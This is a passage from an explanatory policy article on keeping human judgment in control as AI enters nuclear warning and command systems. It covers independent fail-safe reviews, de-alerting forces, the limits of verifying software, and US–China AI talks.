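Most of this would cost little compared with the at least $1.7 trillion that the Federation estimates the United States will spend on modernising its nuclear forces over 30 years. The weakness is in who would decide whether a system is good enough, because the memo sets no pass mark and gives nobody explicit power to block a system that does badly. Strategic Command would help test software that it also wants to use. Its commander told senators in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", so it may judge the software too leniently.

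### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) describes an alternative, the fail-safe review, in which independence is central. Independent reviewers periodically make a comprehensive check of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. They look for faults like the back door for submarine launch orders that the Pentagon found in the 1990s.

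Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that human judgment remained central, and that tests could show whether the technology worked. Reviewers now also have to look beyond nuclear command, because AI used in intelligence analysis, cyber operations or targeting can affect how leaders interpret a warning. Williams adds that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need people from both groups.

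Reviewers could start by mapping every place where AI output might reach a nuclear decision. They could then insert a false item into a simulation, such as a mistaken report of a launcher leaving its garrison, and see whether anyone corrects it before it reaches the leaders' briefing. Testing each program separately could miss a failure to catch the error, since each program might correctly handle the information it received.

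Reviews need repeating because the software changes. If reviews take place every five years and engineers update a model every three months, up to 19 updates could come between one review and the next. Each major update would need its own smaller check, or the full review would soon be out of date.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out such reviews. A rival could not read a secret review, but a government could publish the review's scope, the reviewers' qualifications and whether officials had accepted the recommendations. These details would be weak evidence, but stronger than a promise alone to keep a human in the loop.

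### Giving leaders more time

Countries could protect human judgment by changing how they keep their forces ready, even if the software stayed the same. A government could stop planning to launch on warning, or make an immediate launch physically impossible. If crews stored warheads away from their missiles and needed several hours to fit them, a 20-minute false alarm could not lead to a launch.

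If warheads are stored apart from their missiles, an attacker might destroy the missiles or the storage sites before the warheads can be fitted. In a crisis, each side could also see the other fitting its warheads and rush to finish first. Separate storage is therefore safest for a country that has other weapons likely to survive, such as submarines on patrol. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that supports lowering the alert levels of nuclear forces, though governments that rely on silo missiles have more to lose by agreeing.

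Physical changes are also the easiest to verify. Inspectors can check whether a missile carries a warhead, and satellites may detect crews moving warheads out of storage. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*), so the two countries would need a new arrangement for inspections. Inspectors cannot verify a purely verbal promise not to launch on warning, because leaders could change their minds within minutes.

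### If nobody can inspect the software

Critics of agreements on nuclear AI raise the serious objection that no country will let a rival examine its warning software, because doing so could reveal which missiles the software fails to recognise. The owner could also change the software after any inspection.

Cryptography could solve a small part of this problem. A government could publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the software's code. If the government later showed that the code still produced the same hash, a rival would know, without reading the code, that it had not changed. But the hash would not show what the software did, whether the warning system was running it, or whether an officer checked its output.

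A rival might get slightly better evidence by watching an exercise. Observers could confirm that the warning computer had no visible connection to the launch network and that an officer had to pass on each message by hand, but they couldn't rule out a hidden connection or a different procedure in wartime. Countries will therefore probably remain far less able to verify human control than to count missiles through inspections.

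The best reply is that many of these measures reduce accidents even if nobody else can check them. If Russia improves its testing, Americans are less likely to die because of a Russian false alarm, whether or not the United States can confirm the improvement. Leaders also have their own reason to act, since they don't want to start a nuclear war by mistake. This argument is strongest for testing, training and displays. It is weaker for changes that might leave a country more exposed, such as storing warheads separately, because leaders will want to know that a rival has done the same.

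Lonergan sees the US–China talks as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. The agreement does not provide for enforcement or verification, and she thinks it should not be judged as arms control. Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Without revealing what their satellites can detect, they could discuss how to test tired operators or how to label simulated data.

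Suspicion could still limit the exchange. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI and raised US export controls instead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. American officials may worry that explaining their tests would help China build better weapons.

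Information that governments do share also has to reach the people who need it. Norway had told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that set off the 1995 false alarm, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.
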